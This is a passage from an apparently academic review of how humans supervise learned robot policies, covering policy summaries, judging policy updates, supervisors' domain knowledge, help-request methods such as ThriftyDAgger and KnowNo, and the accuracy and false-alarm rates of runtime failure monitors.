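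Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final guess, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. Final scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, averaged 1.9 for ASQ-IT and 1.4 for HIGHLIGHTS. The groups were too small for a statistical test, and they differed from the start. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the exact trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users.

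Despite their good guesses, three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users rejected the correct trigger in favour of a vaguer one. Several complained that they could not find clips that would test their ideas, and one said that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". They also wanted to see more of what led up to each moment, because the clips clustered around near-crashes and often left out the event that had triggered the car's behaviour. Choosing moments by how much is at stake has this weakness in general, because the stakes are highest just before the harm and the cause may come some time earlier.

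ASQ-IT can mislead users because it returns only clips that match the whole query. One student asked for clips in which the car ended up in lane 1, hoping to see it attempt the manoeuvre and perhaps crash. The experimenter had to explain the matching rule to the student. A car that crashed on the way to lane 1 never arrived there, so its clip would not appear. A user who does not realise this could watch a dozen successful lane changes and conclude that the car always succeeds.

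The fault-finding study provides little evidence about people without a technical background. In a separate test, Amitai and colleagues gave 40 laypeople about ten minutes of training and asked them to match queries with clips and written descriptions. About 90% of answers were correct on four of the six questions. Most mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of", or ignoring the condition on what happens in the middle of the clip. Laypeople can evidently learn to read the queries, but this test didn't measure whether they would think of the right ones, which depends partly on what they know about the task. Amitai and colleagues suggest that users start with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression and then use queries to explore particular behaviours. This seems sensible because the HIGHLIGHTS users had good first guesses and lacked only a way to check them.

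### States the robot seldom reaches

Both approaches can show only what the recordings contain. A robot that always starts work in the same place may follow nearly the same path every time, so its recordings don't show what it would do elsewhere. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, take the robot off its path. They run the policy and pause it at a random moment. A second policy then steers the robot somewhere it would not normally go, after which the original policy resumes control and the researchers record what happens. They call the result a counterfactual trajectory, because it shows what the robot would do if it found itself in that state. They steer the robot to a new state instead of placing it in a random one because some random states are impossible to reach, and watching the robot there would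 teach the user nothing useful.

The idea was tested in a simulated building with four connected rooms. The program had learned to reach a goal from the top-left room, but it usually failed when it started in the room used for the test. Thirty online participants each watched ten clips: ten people saw counterfactual trajectories, ten saw critical states, and ten saw random runs. They then saw the program in the test room and had to pick its real behaviour from three possible continuations, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The counterfactual group was right 36% of the time, the critical-states group 15%, and the random-runs group 4%.

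Participants who saw the counterfactual clips did significantly better than the others but hardly better than guessing. The 15% for critical states is more worrying because it is worse than random guessing. Those participants had watched the program only in conditions it could handle, and one of the wrong answers showed a program that always succeeded in the test room. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed a program that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere.

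In a second task, participants only had to predict whether the program would succeed from a given starting point. They were right 69% of the time with counterfactual clips, 64% with critical states and 63% with random runs, but the differences were not significant.

These results limit what the 2018 highway study can support. Its participants judged the cars in the same kind of traffic that the critical states came from. In the four-room study, the people who saw critical states had to predict behaviour in a room their clips hadn't shown, and they did worse than guessing. A supervisor who receives a robot tested in one warehouse and uses it in another is closer to the position of the four-room participants. The comparison is imperfect because Frost and colleagues picked critical states by entropy, which Huang's team had found less reliable than action values, and used very small groups.

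Producing counterfactual trajectories for a real robot would also be harder. In the four rooms, the researchers could write a program that steered to any reachable square. For a car or a robot arm, someone would have to build or train such a policy, probably in a simulator. Even then, the clips would not prepare users for a change that affects the robot everywhere, such as a wet floor that makes its wheels slip.

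### When the robot is retrained

A summary describes one version of a policy. If the manufacturer retrains the robot, the new version may not be better, and users who learned what to expect from the old one may be wrong about it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how well people judge such updates. Participants watched a program move around a small board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and corrected actions they disagreed with. The system then offered a replacement, from six ready-made policies, that agreed better with the corrections. Each participant completed five rounds.

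The researchers analysed data from 280 people in four groups. One group only received a notice that the program had changed, and had to accept the new version. The other three watched the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. One of these groups watched them on the board where the participant had just made corrections, another on a random board, and the last on the board where the two versions' scores differed most (a salient contrast).

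The salient contrast made the biggest difference when an update had failed to improve the program across a range of boards. People who saw it chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the board they had corrected (p = 0.0002). The second group therefore accepted failed updates more often than not, even though the researchers had told everyone that an update could make the program worse. In the group that had to accept every change, about a third of the updates failed in this way.

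Replaying the same board did help people judge whether the program had improved on that board. When it had, they recognised this 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the salient contrast. The replay group also found it easier to see how their corrections had changed the program's behaviour, and overall satisfaction was about the same in both groups. A manufacturer that chose a display by asking customers which they preferred could easily pick the one that lets bad updates through.

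The salient contrast applies the idea behind critical states to two policies by picking the board where the choice between them matters most. The researchers could find that board easily in the experiment because they knew the exact scoring rule. For a real robot, they would have to rely on estimated values, which contain errors, or look for states where the two policies act differently. The six policies also had deliberately different priorities, whereas routine retraining may change a robot more subtly. Solomon and colleagues did not test whether people would notice a small but dangerous change among many harmless ones.

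## What the user has to know about the task

A summary can show a user the right states, but she still has to judge them and later decide when to take control. Both depend on what she already knows about the task.

### The argument for showing critical states

Huang and colleagues expect a user who has seen a robot's critical states to know when to take control. They start from the premise "We assume a human expert at the task" and compare two sets of states. $C_h$ contains the states that this person considers critical, and $C_\pi$ contains those that the policy treats as critical. Any state $s$ that the robot meets while working then falls into one of three cases:

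1. $s \notin C_h$: she leaves the robot alone.
2. $s \in C_h$ and $s \in C_\pi$: she trusts the robot, because she has already approved what it does there.
3. $s \in C_h$ and $s \notin C_\pi$: she takes control immediately.

A user who noticed such a gap in advance could have refused to use the robot. Huang and colleagues therefore describe the third case as a missed critical state that the user forgot about when she approved the policy.

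The argument works if the user is right about which states are critical. Huang and colleagues call $C_h$ the ground truth but note that it may differ between people. When two users disagree about whether a state is critical, one of them must be wrong. For a user who lacks domain knowledge, the argument needs a third set, $C^*$, the states that really are critical. Nobody can list all of $C^*$ for driving, but experienced drivers could label a sample of states, and a good simulator could measure how much wrong actions worsen the outcome in other states.

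### When the user can be wrong

For a state that really is critical, there are four combinations:

| | The robot treats the state as critical | The robot does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The user recognises it** | She leaves the robot alone if its action is right | She takes control |
| **The user does not** | The robot's behaviour could teach her something | Nobody raises the alarm |

A passenger who has never learned to drive is riding in a self-driving car on a winter morning. When a lorry ahead brakes hard, she and the car both recognise a critical state. When a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crosswalk, she recognises one but the car may not. Then the car comes to a bridge, which can ice over before the road on either side because cold air also flows underneath it. She doesn't know this. If the car slows down, she could learn from that. If the car hasn't learned about icy bridges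 either, it keeps its speed and she sees no reason to object.

Both versions of the bridge example fall under the first case of the three-case argument, because the passenger does not consider the state critical. She leaves the car alone each time. That is the right choice if the car slows down, but it could be disastrous if the car doesn't. An alert based on the policy's own scores would not help her in the second version, because those scores look normal.

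The user is also less certain to learn from the robot than the table suggests. To this passenger, slowing down for a dry-looking bridge looks much like stopping at an empty crosswalk, and she cannot tell from the pictures alone which state is spurious. Huang and colleagues would count both as false positives, because the policy treats them as critical and she does not, and would let her decline the car for that reason. She might therefore reject a car for taking a precaution she doesn't know is needed. Or she might defer to the car and accept the stop at the empty crosswalk too.

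Besides recognising a critical state, the user has to know what the robot should do in it. She might see that a swaying trailer is dangerous but not know whether the car should brake hard or ease off gradually, and so approve the wrong action. And if she sees danger where there is none, she would follow the third case and take control immediately, which can itself be dangerous on a busy road.

### Tests on tasks that most people understand

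The 2018 studies could hardly have revealed these problems. The Pong participants agreed on which positions were critical before they saw any policy, and their answer matched the researchers'. $C_h$ and $C^*$ were therefore practically the same for the test positions, which leaves the bottom row of the table empty. The highway study required slightly more knowledge of the task, but most adults can look at a road from above and see that one car is about to hit another.

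Researchers have good reason to choose such tasks, since online participants have only a few minutes to learn one. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes a study in which non-experts in machine learning had to identify which of two programs playing Space Invaders was flawed. The researchers chose the game partly because it is quick to learn. Participants in such studies lack technical expertise but have, or soon acquire, the domain knowledge they need. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how well a new employee could supervise a packing robot without knowing which goods break.

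### Generalising from a few examples

Even an expert has to work out from a handful of states how the robot will behave in others. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) measured how well people do this. The researchers recruited 147 people online and gave each a summary of one program's behaviour. With the summary still on the screen, participants predicted what the program would do in nine states that were not in the summary. Good predictions earned a bonus of up to a dollar.

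About half the participants saw a program that treated a simulated HIV patient by switching two drugs on or off. Bar charts showed six measurements from the patient's blood. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements, so medical knowledge helped little. The other participants saw a program that moved across a grid of coloured tiles, where each of five colours gave a different reward.

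In the HIV task, people predicted 33% or 45% of actions correctly, depending on the type of summary, compared with 25% for guessing. In the grid task, they predicted 37% or 38% correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. People clearly learned something from the examples, but they still predicted more than half of the actions incorrectly.

Participants also described how they had made their predictions. In the HIV task, 78% had looked for a similar patient in the summary and copied the treatment, and only one person had tried to work out what a drug was for. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue square, and 15% described copying. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. Those who inferred a goal predicted 66% of actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who copied. However, the groups were small (20 and 11 people), and quicker participants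 may have been better at both inferring goals and predicting actions.

A summary can suit one way of reasoning better than another. Lage and colleagues prepared one type of summary for people who copy and another for people who infer goals. In the HIV task, where nearly everyone copied, the summaries for copiers produced the 45% and the others produced the 33% (p < 0.001). In the grid task, the type of summary made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that people copy more in unfamiliar domains. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, a destination is easier to spot on a map than in a bar chart.

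Neither way of reasoning helps much with a missed critical state. Someone who copies would treat the pedestrian away from the crosswalk like the one on it and expect the car to stop. Someone who infers goals would conclude that the car avoids hitting people and expect the same. Inferring goals worked on the grid because that program pursued its goal consistently. A policy with a gap in its training behaves as if it had the goal in some places but not others, and a user has little chance of guessing where.

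People can also generalise from the wrong features. Some participants thought the grid program was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it went by colour alone. More examples would not necessarily correct this. In a driving experiment in her thesis, Huang found that how well people predicted a car's path did not correlate with the total number of example situations they saw, but did rise with the number of helpful ones. Lage and colleagues did not select states by how critical they were, so their percentages may not apply to the summaries described earlier, but their participants also had to infer the rest of a policy for themselves.

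### Novices, intermediates and experienced operators

The tunnel experiment by Jiang, Sikka and colleagues is closer to real supervision, because participants had to notice trouble and respond to it. Novices intervened earlier than the others, but their waypoints did not significantly improve on the robot acting alone. They were about as confident as the experienced group.

The 27 participants were staff and doctoral students at the Australian research organisation CSIRO and at Monash University. All watched an instruction video, practised placing waypoints and took a quiz on the task, with feedback. The novices therefore knew the aim of the mission and how to use the controls, but they knew little about what the robot could do by itself.

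The researchers later sorted participants by self-reported experience with AI, robotics and similar simulations into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. These groups do not fully separate domain knowledge from robotics expertise, because participants could qualify as experienced through either the simulator or a background in AI and robotics. The most informative comparison for domain knowledge is between the experienced operators and the intermediates, who knew something about robots but were new to the mission. The experienced group's robots covered more ground, but the researchers call the difference marginal (p = 0.05).

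Intervening early can help, since a robot about to get stuck loses less time if help arrives sooner. The novices' larger problem was probably the instructions they gave the robot. A waypoint sets a direction as well as a place, and experienced operators used it to turn the robot away from the obstacle. Novices and intermediates often set the wrong direction, which sent the robot on detours. They could see that something was wrong, so knowing how to respond would have helped them more than an alert.

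The study's design may have made the novices look worse than they would be in practice. Each person could intervene only once per run, so nobody could correct a bad waypoint. The simulation also stopped as soon as a participant placed a waypoint, and the researchers worked out the consequences later, so the novices never saw their waypoints fail. That may be why their confidence stayed high. Even so, a designer cannot rely on new supervisors to say when a task is beyond their ability.

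All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and most preferred being asked to deciding for themselves when to step in. The published test statistic is consistent with a majority of 16 or 17 of the 27 participants, assuming the test compared three equally likely answers. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues write that the preference was especially strong among novices, but expertise had no significant effect on it.

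The degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated each person's four runs as unrelated. The test of intervention timing has 96 error degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating random variation. Twenty-seven people with four runs each give 108 measurements, and subtracting one for each of the 12 combinations of group and map leaves 96, the right number if the runs are unrelated. But a person who is impatient on one map is probably impatient on the next, so a comparison between groups should count people instead of runs. Subtracting one for each of the three groups from 27 people leaves 24 error degrees of freedom.

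Another problem is that the F statistic reported for ground covered, which compares the differences between groups with random variation, doesn't match the results table. The reported value is 2.97, but the sums of squares in the table give about 0.02. The table's figure for random variation may be a misprint, since the published effect size fits one about 150 times smaller. The comparison between novices and the robot alone (p = 0.13) also doesn't show that novices were no help. With only eleven novices, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

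### Supplying the missing knowledge

One way to help the passenger on the bridge is to show her what would happen if the car did something else. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) presents COViz, which shows the outcome of a program's chosen action beside that of an alternative. Its user studies tested whether people could identify a program's preferences, not whether they could supervise it. COViz changes only one action, and the researchers point out that in continuous tasks a single change may be negligible or easy to reverse. This should be less of a problem in critical states, where one wrong action is supposed to matter.

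*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) looks for a sequence of actions that would have prevented a failure. It favours sequences that make few, small and recent changes to the original actions. After a crash, for example, it might show that slowing down a little a few moments earlier would have been enough. It also checks whether the new sequence still works when conditions vary, such as the behaviour of other cars. In a user study on a highway-driving task, Gajcin and Dusparic compared these sequences with explanations that gave no such advice. They had reason to test this because earlier user studies of counterfactual explanations in supervised learning had ambiguous results and suggested that such explanations might make people falsely confident. Learning how to avoid one crash also may not tell people which other situations call for the same response.

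Such displays also depend on where the predicted consequences come from. If they come from the policy's own estimates, a car that has not learned about ice will predict a safe crossing at any speed. A separate simulator could show the skid, but only if its designers thought to include ice.

For each state in a summary, the interface might show what several task experts, such as experienced drivers, would do there and whether they consider it critical. The passenger would then learn that the bridge calls for caution, unlike the empty crosswalk. Experts could also add critical states that a summary built from the policy's own scores leaves out because the policy missed them. Expert answers are therefore the most promising way to deal with states that neither the user nor the robot recognises as critical, although experts can label only situations that they are shown or think of themselves.

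The closest tested system helps people write robot programs, not supervise robots at work. *RoboCritics* (2026) describes software in which automatic critics, based on expert knowledge, check a program for problems such as collisions, excessive joint speed and places where the arm could pinch someone. The user can press a button to fix a problem before running the program. The study compared people with and without the critics, but it scored their programs with the same kinds of critic, so a higher score would partly show that people had followed the software's advice. The critics supply knowledge of robot safety, not of the task, so a program that packs the eggs under the tins could still pass every check.

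Training with feedback has been tested more with users. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) teaches people how a delivery robot weighs mud against distance. The robot first makes a short detour around mud, which suggests that mud carries a penalty. It then drives straight through when the detour would be longer, which puts a limit on that penalty. The learner then predicts the robot's path in a new place. If she gets it wrong, she sees the correct path, another demonstration aimed at her mistake and another test. The software keeps an estimate of what she believes and uses it to choose demonstrations. The user study measured regret, which is how much less reward the learner's predicted path would earn than the robot's best one. The method reduced regret by 43% compared with a baseline.

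More elaborate exercises have yet to show a clear benefit. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 online participants the policies of two simple simulated robots. One group only predicted each robot's path, another also explained its predictions, and a third had to explain and correct a wrong path. The thesis suggests that the added exercises improved retention, and the averages moved in that direction. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many paths they predicted correctly, either immediately (p = 0.53) or when 30 participants returned a day or so later (p = 0.87). As in the grid task of Lage and colleagues, people who reasoned about rewards and costs mostly predicted best.

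These lessons teach the user what the robot will do, but not what it should do. Lee and colleagues assume that the learner already understands everything about the task except how the robot weighs its rewards. Narayan replaced the mud with yellow squares so that participants could not draw on what they knew about mud. A user could complete such training, correctly predict that the car will keep its speed on the icy bridge, and still see nothing wrong with that. Someone with domain knowledge would see the same prediction as a reason to take control.

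None of these studies tested whether extra information helps people without domain knowledge supervise a working robot. A designer can also limit how often the robot relies on a supervisor's judgement. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, a follow-up to the tunnel experiment, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to ask mainly when help was likely to be useful. With 20 mostly novice supervisors, the robot explored more ground this way than when it used fixed rules for asking.

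## Deciding when the robot should call for help

A robot that sent its supervisor a help request in every critical state would often interrupt her when she had nothing to add. For example, a car approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk is in a critical state, since most actions other than braking could injure someone. If the car reliably brakes there, it has no reason to ask for help.

A help request is useful when much depends on what happens next, the robot may well fail, and the person would probably do better. A simple inequality combines these conditions:

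$$V\,(p_H - p_R) > c$$

Here $V$ is how much better success is than failure, $p_R$ is the probability that the robot succeeds alone, $p_H$ is the probability that it succeeds with this person's help, and $c$ is the penalty for interrupting her. Suppose $V$ is 100 and $c$ is 5. If the robot succeeds 98% of the time alone and 99% with help, a request gains 1, which is less than the penalty. If the figures are 60% and 95%, it gains 35. If the supervisor is a novice whose help lowers the robot's chances from 60% to 55%, the request does harm even if $c$ is 0.

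The criticality scores described earlier measure how much the choice of action matters, but not what the supervisor can do. Designers rarely know all four numbers, so each method below estimates some and makes assumptions about the rest.

### Novelty, risk and a budget for requests

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that learns by imitation and hands control to a person when a state looks unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. They designed the method mainly for training, when the person's corrections become new examples for the robot, but the same rules can trigger requests for help after training.

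To test for novelty, the researchers train five neural networks on different random samples of the human demonstrations. The networks output nearly the same movement in familiar states, but their outputs diverge in states unlike any in the demonstrations. The program computes the variance across the five networks for each part of the movement, such as sideways shift or rotation, and averages these variances.

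The risk test uses a further network:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}_G(s,a)$$

$\hat{Q}_G(s,a)$ estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with a slight discount for taking longer. The robot needs this second test because it can also fail in familiar states. In the main task, an arm had to thread a ring over a peg, and the ring sometimes jammed against the peg's side. The risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states, but the novelty test triggers a request for help in those states anyway.

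Unlike criticality, risk is also high when every available action leads to failure. A robot using the risk test therefore calls for help in that situation, although neither test estimates whether the person can help.

The program sets both thresholds from a budget the user chooses, such as 1% of timesteps. It finds the risk value that only 1% of the robot's past states exceed, and does the same for novelty. Because each test gets the full budget, the total can approach twice that budget. In the ring task, with a budget of 1%, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of timesteps and risk at 0.79%. The budget also limits the number of requests without ensuring that they are worthwhile, since a nearly perfect robot would still flag roughly the riskiest 1% of its states and a poor one might flag no more.

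The robot takes control back when the movement it would make is close to the one the person is making and the estimated risk of its current state is below the median for its past states. This is much stricter than the threshold for calling for help, and the gap keeps control from flipping back and forth.

Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the average number of actions the person takes in each one. If switching costs ten timesteps, ten takeovers of five actions each cost 150, while three takeovers of twenty actions cost only 90. This is why the method favours fewer, longer takeovers.

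The rule for handing control back treats the person's movements as correct. This makes sense for the expert who supervised the robot's training, but a novice who steers the ring the wrong way would disagree with a robot that is right, and so keep control for longer.

Both tests contributed to the result. After training, the robot threaded the ring without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when the researchers left out either test. It succeeded in 57 after training in which the expert chose when to step in.

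### Three robots and a card game

In the user study, ten people aged 18 to 37 supervised three simulated arms doing the ring task. Some had no experience with robotics or AI. Between requests, they played Concentration, a game of finding matching pairs of cards from memory. When a chime sounded, they switched screens and steered the arm that needed help. If several arms requested help at once, their requests waited in a queue.

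Each participant used four systems in random order. SafeDAgger asks for help when it predicts that the robot's movement would differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger makes the same prediction but hands control back to the robot less readily. HG-DAgger never asks, so participants had to watch all three arms and didn't play cards. The table gives the averages.

| System | Rings threaded | Takeovers | Card pairs found |
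|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | – |

With ThriftyDAgger, people got 80% more rings onto pegs and found 58% more pairs in their game than with the next best system. They also rated mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5, using questions from the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, and both ratings were lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for the other two systems. Participants complained that SafeDAgger kept asking for help in very similar states and left them little time to play.

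People rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger similarly, even though they threaded far fewer rings with LazyDAgger. A designer therefore cannot rely on how people feel about the requests to judge whether the robot is asking for help at the right moments.

The study was small, and its task suited non-experts. Anyone can see that a ring belongs over a peg, so participants needed practice with the controls but hardly any domain knowledge. The robot could also wait for help, so a slow response caused only a delay.

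### Asking when several actions seem plausible

People may be able to answer a robot's question without the practice that steering it takes. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions and use a large language model to plan their next step. If someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, KnowNo determines whether the robot should act or ask which one.

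The language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past errors.

The designer first collects calibration data. The experiments used 400 example situations, each with the correct option marked. For every example, the program computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With $N$ examples and a tolerated failure rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold $\hat{q}$ is the score at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$. For 400 examples and a target of 85% success, this is the 341st score. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option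 whose probability is at least $1-\hat{q}$. It carries out the option if exactly one remains and asks the user to choose if more than one does.

Suppose $\hat{q}$ is 0.7, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.3 to stay in the set. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay and the robot asks for help. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot acts without asking. The correct option met the threshold in about 85% of the calibration examples, so it should meet it in about 85% of new situations of the same kind. Ren and colleagues make the threshold slightly stricter to allow for an unlucky choice of examples. For tasks with several steps, they score each example by its worst step, so the target applies to the whole task.

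This works even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the robot asks for help more often with a worse model. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. It still met the 85% target for choosing correct steps, but it needed help in 86% of situations, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the main model used.

KnowNo reduced the amount of human help by 10 to 24% compared with other ways of deciding when to ask. In one test, a real arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. The model had been told only some of those preferences. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a simpler method with about the same success rate, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the trials. The arm completed 74% of the tasks with KnowNo and 38% without any help.

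The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and leave human error to future work. Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks and asks for help in 60 of them. The correct option is on the list in 51 of those 60, and the robot succeeds in 34 of the 40 tasks it does without asking. That makes 85 successes, the guaranteed number. If the person picks the correct option in only 80% of the 51 cases where it is listed, the total falls to about 75, even though the robot has worked as designed.

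Whether a non-expert can be expected to answer correctly depends on the question. A user knows best whether she wants the cola or the lemonade, but to choose which bowl to put in the microwave, she needs to know that metal can start a fire. KnowNo cannot distinguish between these two kinds of question. It also uses the same threshold for a possible fire as for the wrong drink, so a designer who cares more about fires would have to set a stricter target for kitchen appliances.

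The guarantee covers only the choice of step. It assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out the step it chooses. When a mobile robot used KnowNo in an office kitchen, its plan was acceptable 87% of the time, but it completed the task only 76% of the time.

### Asking when the supervisor is doubtful

The methods so far base the decision to call on the robot's chances of success or its uncertainty. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) bases it on how much the supervisor trusts the robot. A simulated robot took objects from grocery shelves while a person watched. The person could interrupt and steer the arm if she thought it was about to fail. The robot succeeded in 97% of easy attempts and 75% of hard ones, where obstacles blocked the direct path.

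The team earned 3 points if the robot collected an object alone, 1 point if it asked for help and none if the person interrupted. The team lost 4 points if the robot failed. In a first experiment, the researchers used data from 33 people to fit a statistical model in which trust is either high or low and changes with experience. Trust can't be observed directly, so the model infers it from the robot's actions, their outcomes and whether the person interrupts. The model estimated that people let the robot attempt a hard object 94% of the time when their trust was high, but 43% when it was low.

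The researchers then computed the best rule for asking. The robot never asks about easy objects, and it asks about a hard one unless the estimated probability that trust is high is above 0.73.

The points largely explain this threshold. If the supervisor lets the robot attempt a hard object, it scores an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points, compared with 1 point for asking. An interrupted attempt scores nothing, so attempting is better than asking only if the supervisor lets the robot continue more than 80% of the time. With the 94% and 43% estimates, this happens when the probability of high trust is above about 0.725. The robot's chance of success is 75% for every hard object, so its decision to ask varies with how likely the supervisor is to interrupt.

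In a second experiment, 18 people worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median team score was 84 with the robot that asked and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). On a trust questionnaire, the average score was 50.7 for the robot that asked and 44.9 for the other (p = 0.034).

This comparison shows that a robot that sometimes asked for help did better than one that never asked, but not that estimating trust was necessary, because the researchers did not test a robot that asked about every hard object. By their estimates, always attempting hard objects should earn almost the same as always asking about them, with 1.02 points for each attempt and 1 for each request.

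Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with a hard object can repair low trust, perhaps because the robot seems cautious. In their model, the chance of this is 13% per request, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be zero. The higher questionnaire scores are better evidence that people liked working with the robot than that their trust was more appropriate. The robot was no better at hard objects than before, and once the model estimated that trust was high, the robot attempted them alone, with an expected failure rate of one in four.

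### Monitors that watch for failure

A robot can choose the right bowl and still drop it. Runtime monitors check for such failures while the robot is moving. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that treat inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress on the task as warning signs. These monitors don't need examples of failure.

Other monitors learn from recorded successes and failures, including several recent ones for policies based on vision-language-action models. SAFE, a monitor from 2025, uses signals inside the policy's network to estimate whether a run will fail. Its training runs are marked only as successes or failures, and it treats every step of a failed run as a sign of failure. If the robot picked up a carrot perfectly and only missed the bowl at the end, SAFE wrongly treats the pickup as a sign of failure too.

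Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a monitor to find where a run went wrong, without anyone marking the moment of failure by hand. Training pushes the most suspicious step of a failed run to score higher than the most suspicious step of a successful one. Within each failed run, it also locates the sharpest rise in the score and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The alarm threshold again comes from conformal prediction, this time using successful runs to limit the rate of false alarms.

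The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing runs a monitor flags and the share of successful runs it does not flag. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table compares Hide-and-Seek with the better of two versions of SAFE on tasks that were not in either monitor's training data.

| Policy and test | Robot's success rate | Hide-and-Seek | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 51.0% | 0.834 | 0.775 |
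| π0, simulated | 84.2% | 0.892 | 0.801 |
| π0.5, simulated | 40.3% | 0.713 | 0.641 |
| π0.5, real arm with cubes | 61.2% | 0.914 | 0.797 |
| π0.5, real arm in a toy kitchen | 63.7% | 0.972 | 0.878 |

Hide-and-Seek is also fast enough to run at every step. It takes about a thousandth of a second, while a general vision-language model that judged the camera images took 2.3 seconds and scored lower.

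These are good results, but they are averages over three settings meant to limit false alarms to 15%, 20% and 25% of successful runs. A balanced accuracy of 0.834 could mean, for example, that a monitor catches 87% of failing runs and wrongly stops 20% of successful ones. The robots in these tests also failed often, which greatly affects what a supervisor would experience.

### Why most alarms can be false

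Imagine a more reliable robot and a better monitor. Out of 1,000 moments, 10 will lead to failure unless someone steps in. The monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest:

| | Failure coming | No failure coming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| **No alarm** | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 15% of the alarms are real. If the same monitor watched a robot that fails as often as OpenVLA did in the simulated tests, 490 out of 1,000 cases would end in failure. The monitor would catch 441 of them and raise about 26 false alarms, so about 94% of its alarms would be real. The monitor is equally accurate in both examples, and a smaller share of its alarms is real in the first only because that robot rarely fails.

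An experienced supervisor might dismiss many of the 50 false alarms at a glance, but a user without domain knowledge may have to treat all 59 alarms alike. If she steps in every time, 50 of her interventions will interrupt a robot that was doing fine. Even with all nine real failures prevented, she would cause more failures than she prevented if more than 18% of those needless interventions made the robot fail. If her help worked in only half of the real cases, the threshold would be 9%. This is a real risk for novices like those in the tunnel experiment, whose waypoints sometimes made the robot do worse.

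If the supervisor ignored every alarm, she would be right about 85% of the time, but the robot would fail in all ten cases. Experience might still lead her to ignore them. If the alarms are independent, there is a 43% chance that her first five are all false, so she could easily conclude that the monitor is broken before it has detected a real problem.

The designer can raise the threshold. If the monitor then caught only 7 of the 10 failures but flagged just 1% of the other moments, the user would get 7 real alarms and about 10 false ones. She could take each alarm more seriously, but the monitor would miss three failures instead of one. That is probably acceptable for a robot that sorts laundry, but not for one that could crush someone's hand.

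### Whether acting on an alarm helps

A true alarm is also useless if it comes too late or if nothing the person can do would help. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether acting on an alarm improves the outcome. The researchers ran a robot in a simulator and saved its complete state at regular intervals. From each saved state, they then had the robot either carry on or perform a fixed recovery routine, in which it froze, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, and pulled back before trying again. They simulated 128,340 such continuations with two vision-language-action policies. They also calculated what would be lost by stopping the robot and restarting the task.

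In one set of tests, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, failed 66 times. Only 14 of these runs had a saved moment from which the robot had an estimated chance of at least 50% of succeeding by carrying on. Adding the recovery routine as a second option raised the number to 34. The other 32 runs had no such moment with either option, so even a perfectly accurate alarm would probably have saved few of them. For a deliberately weakened version of the robot, however, the routine made fewer failures recoverable, 41 out of 87 instead of 51.

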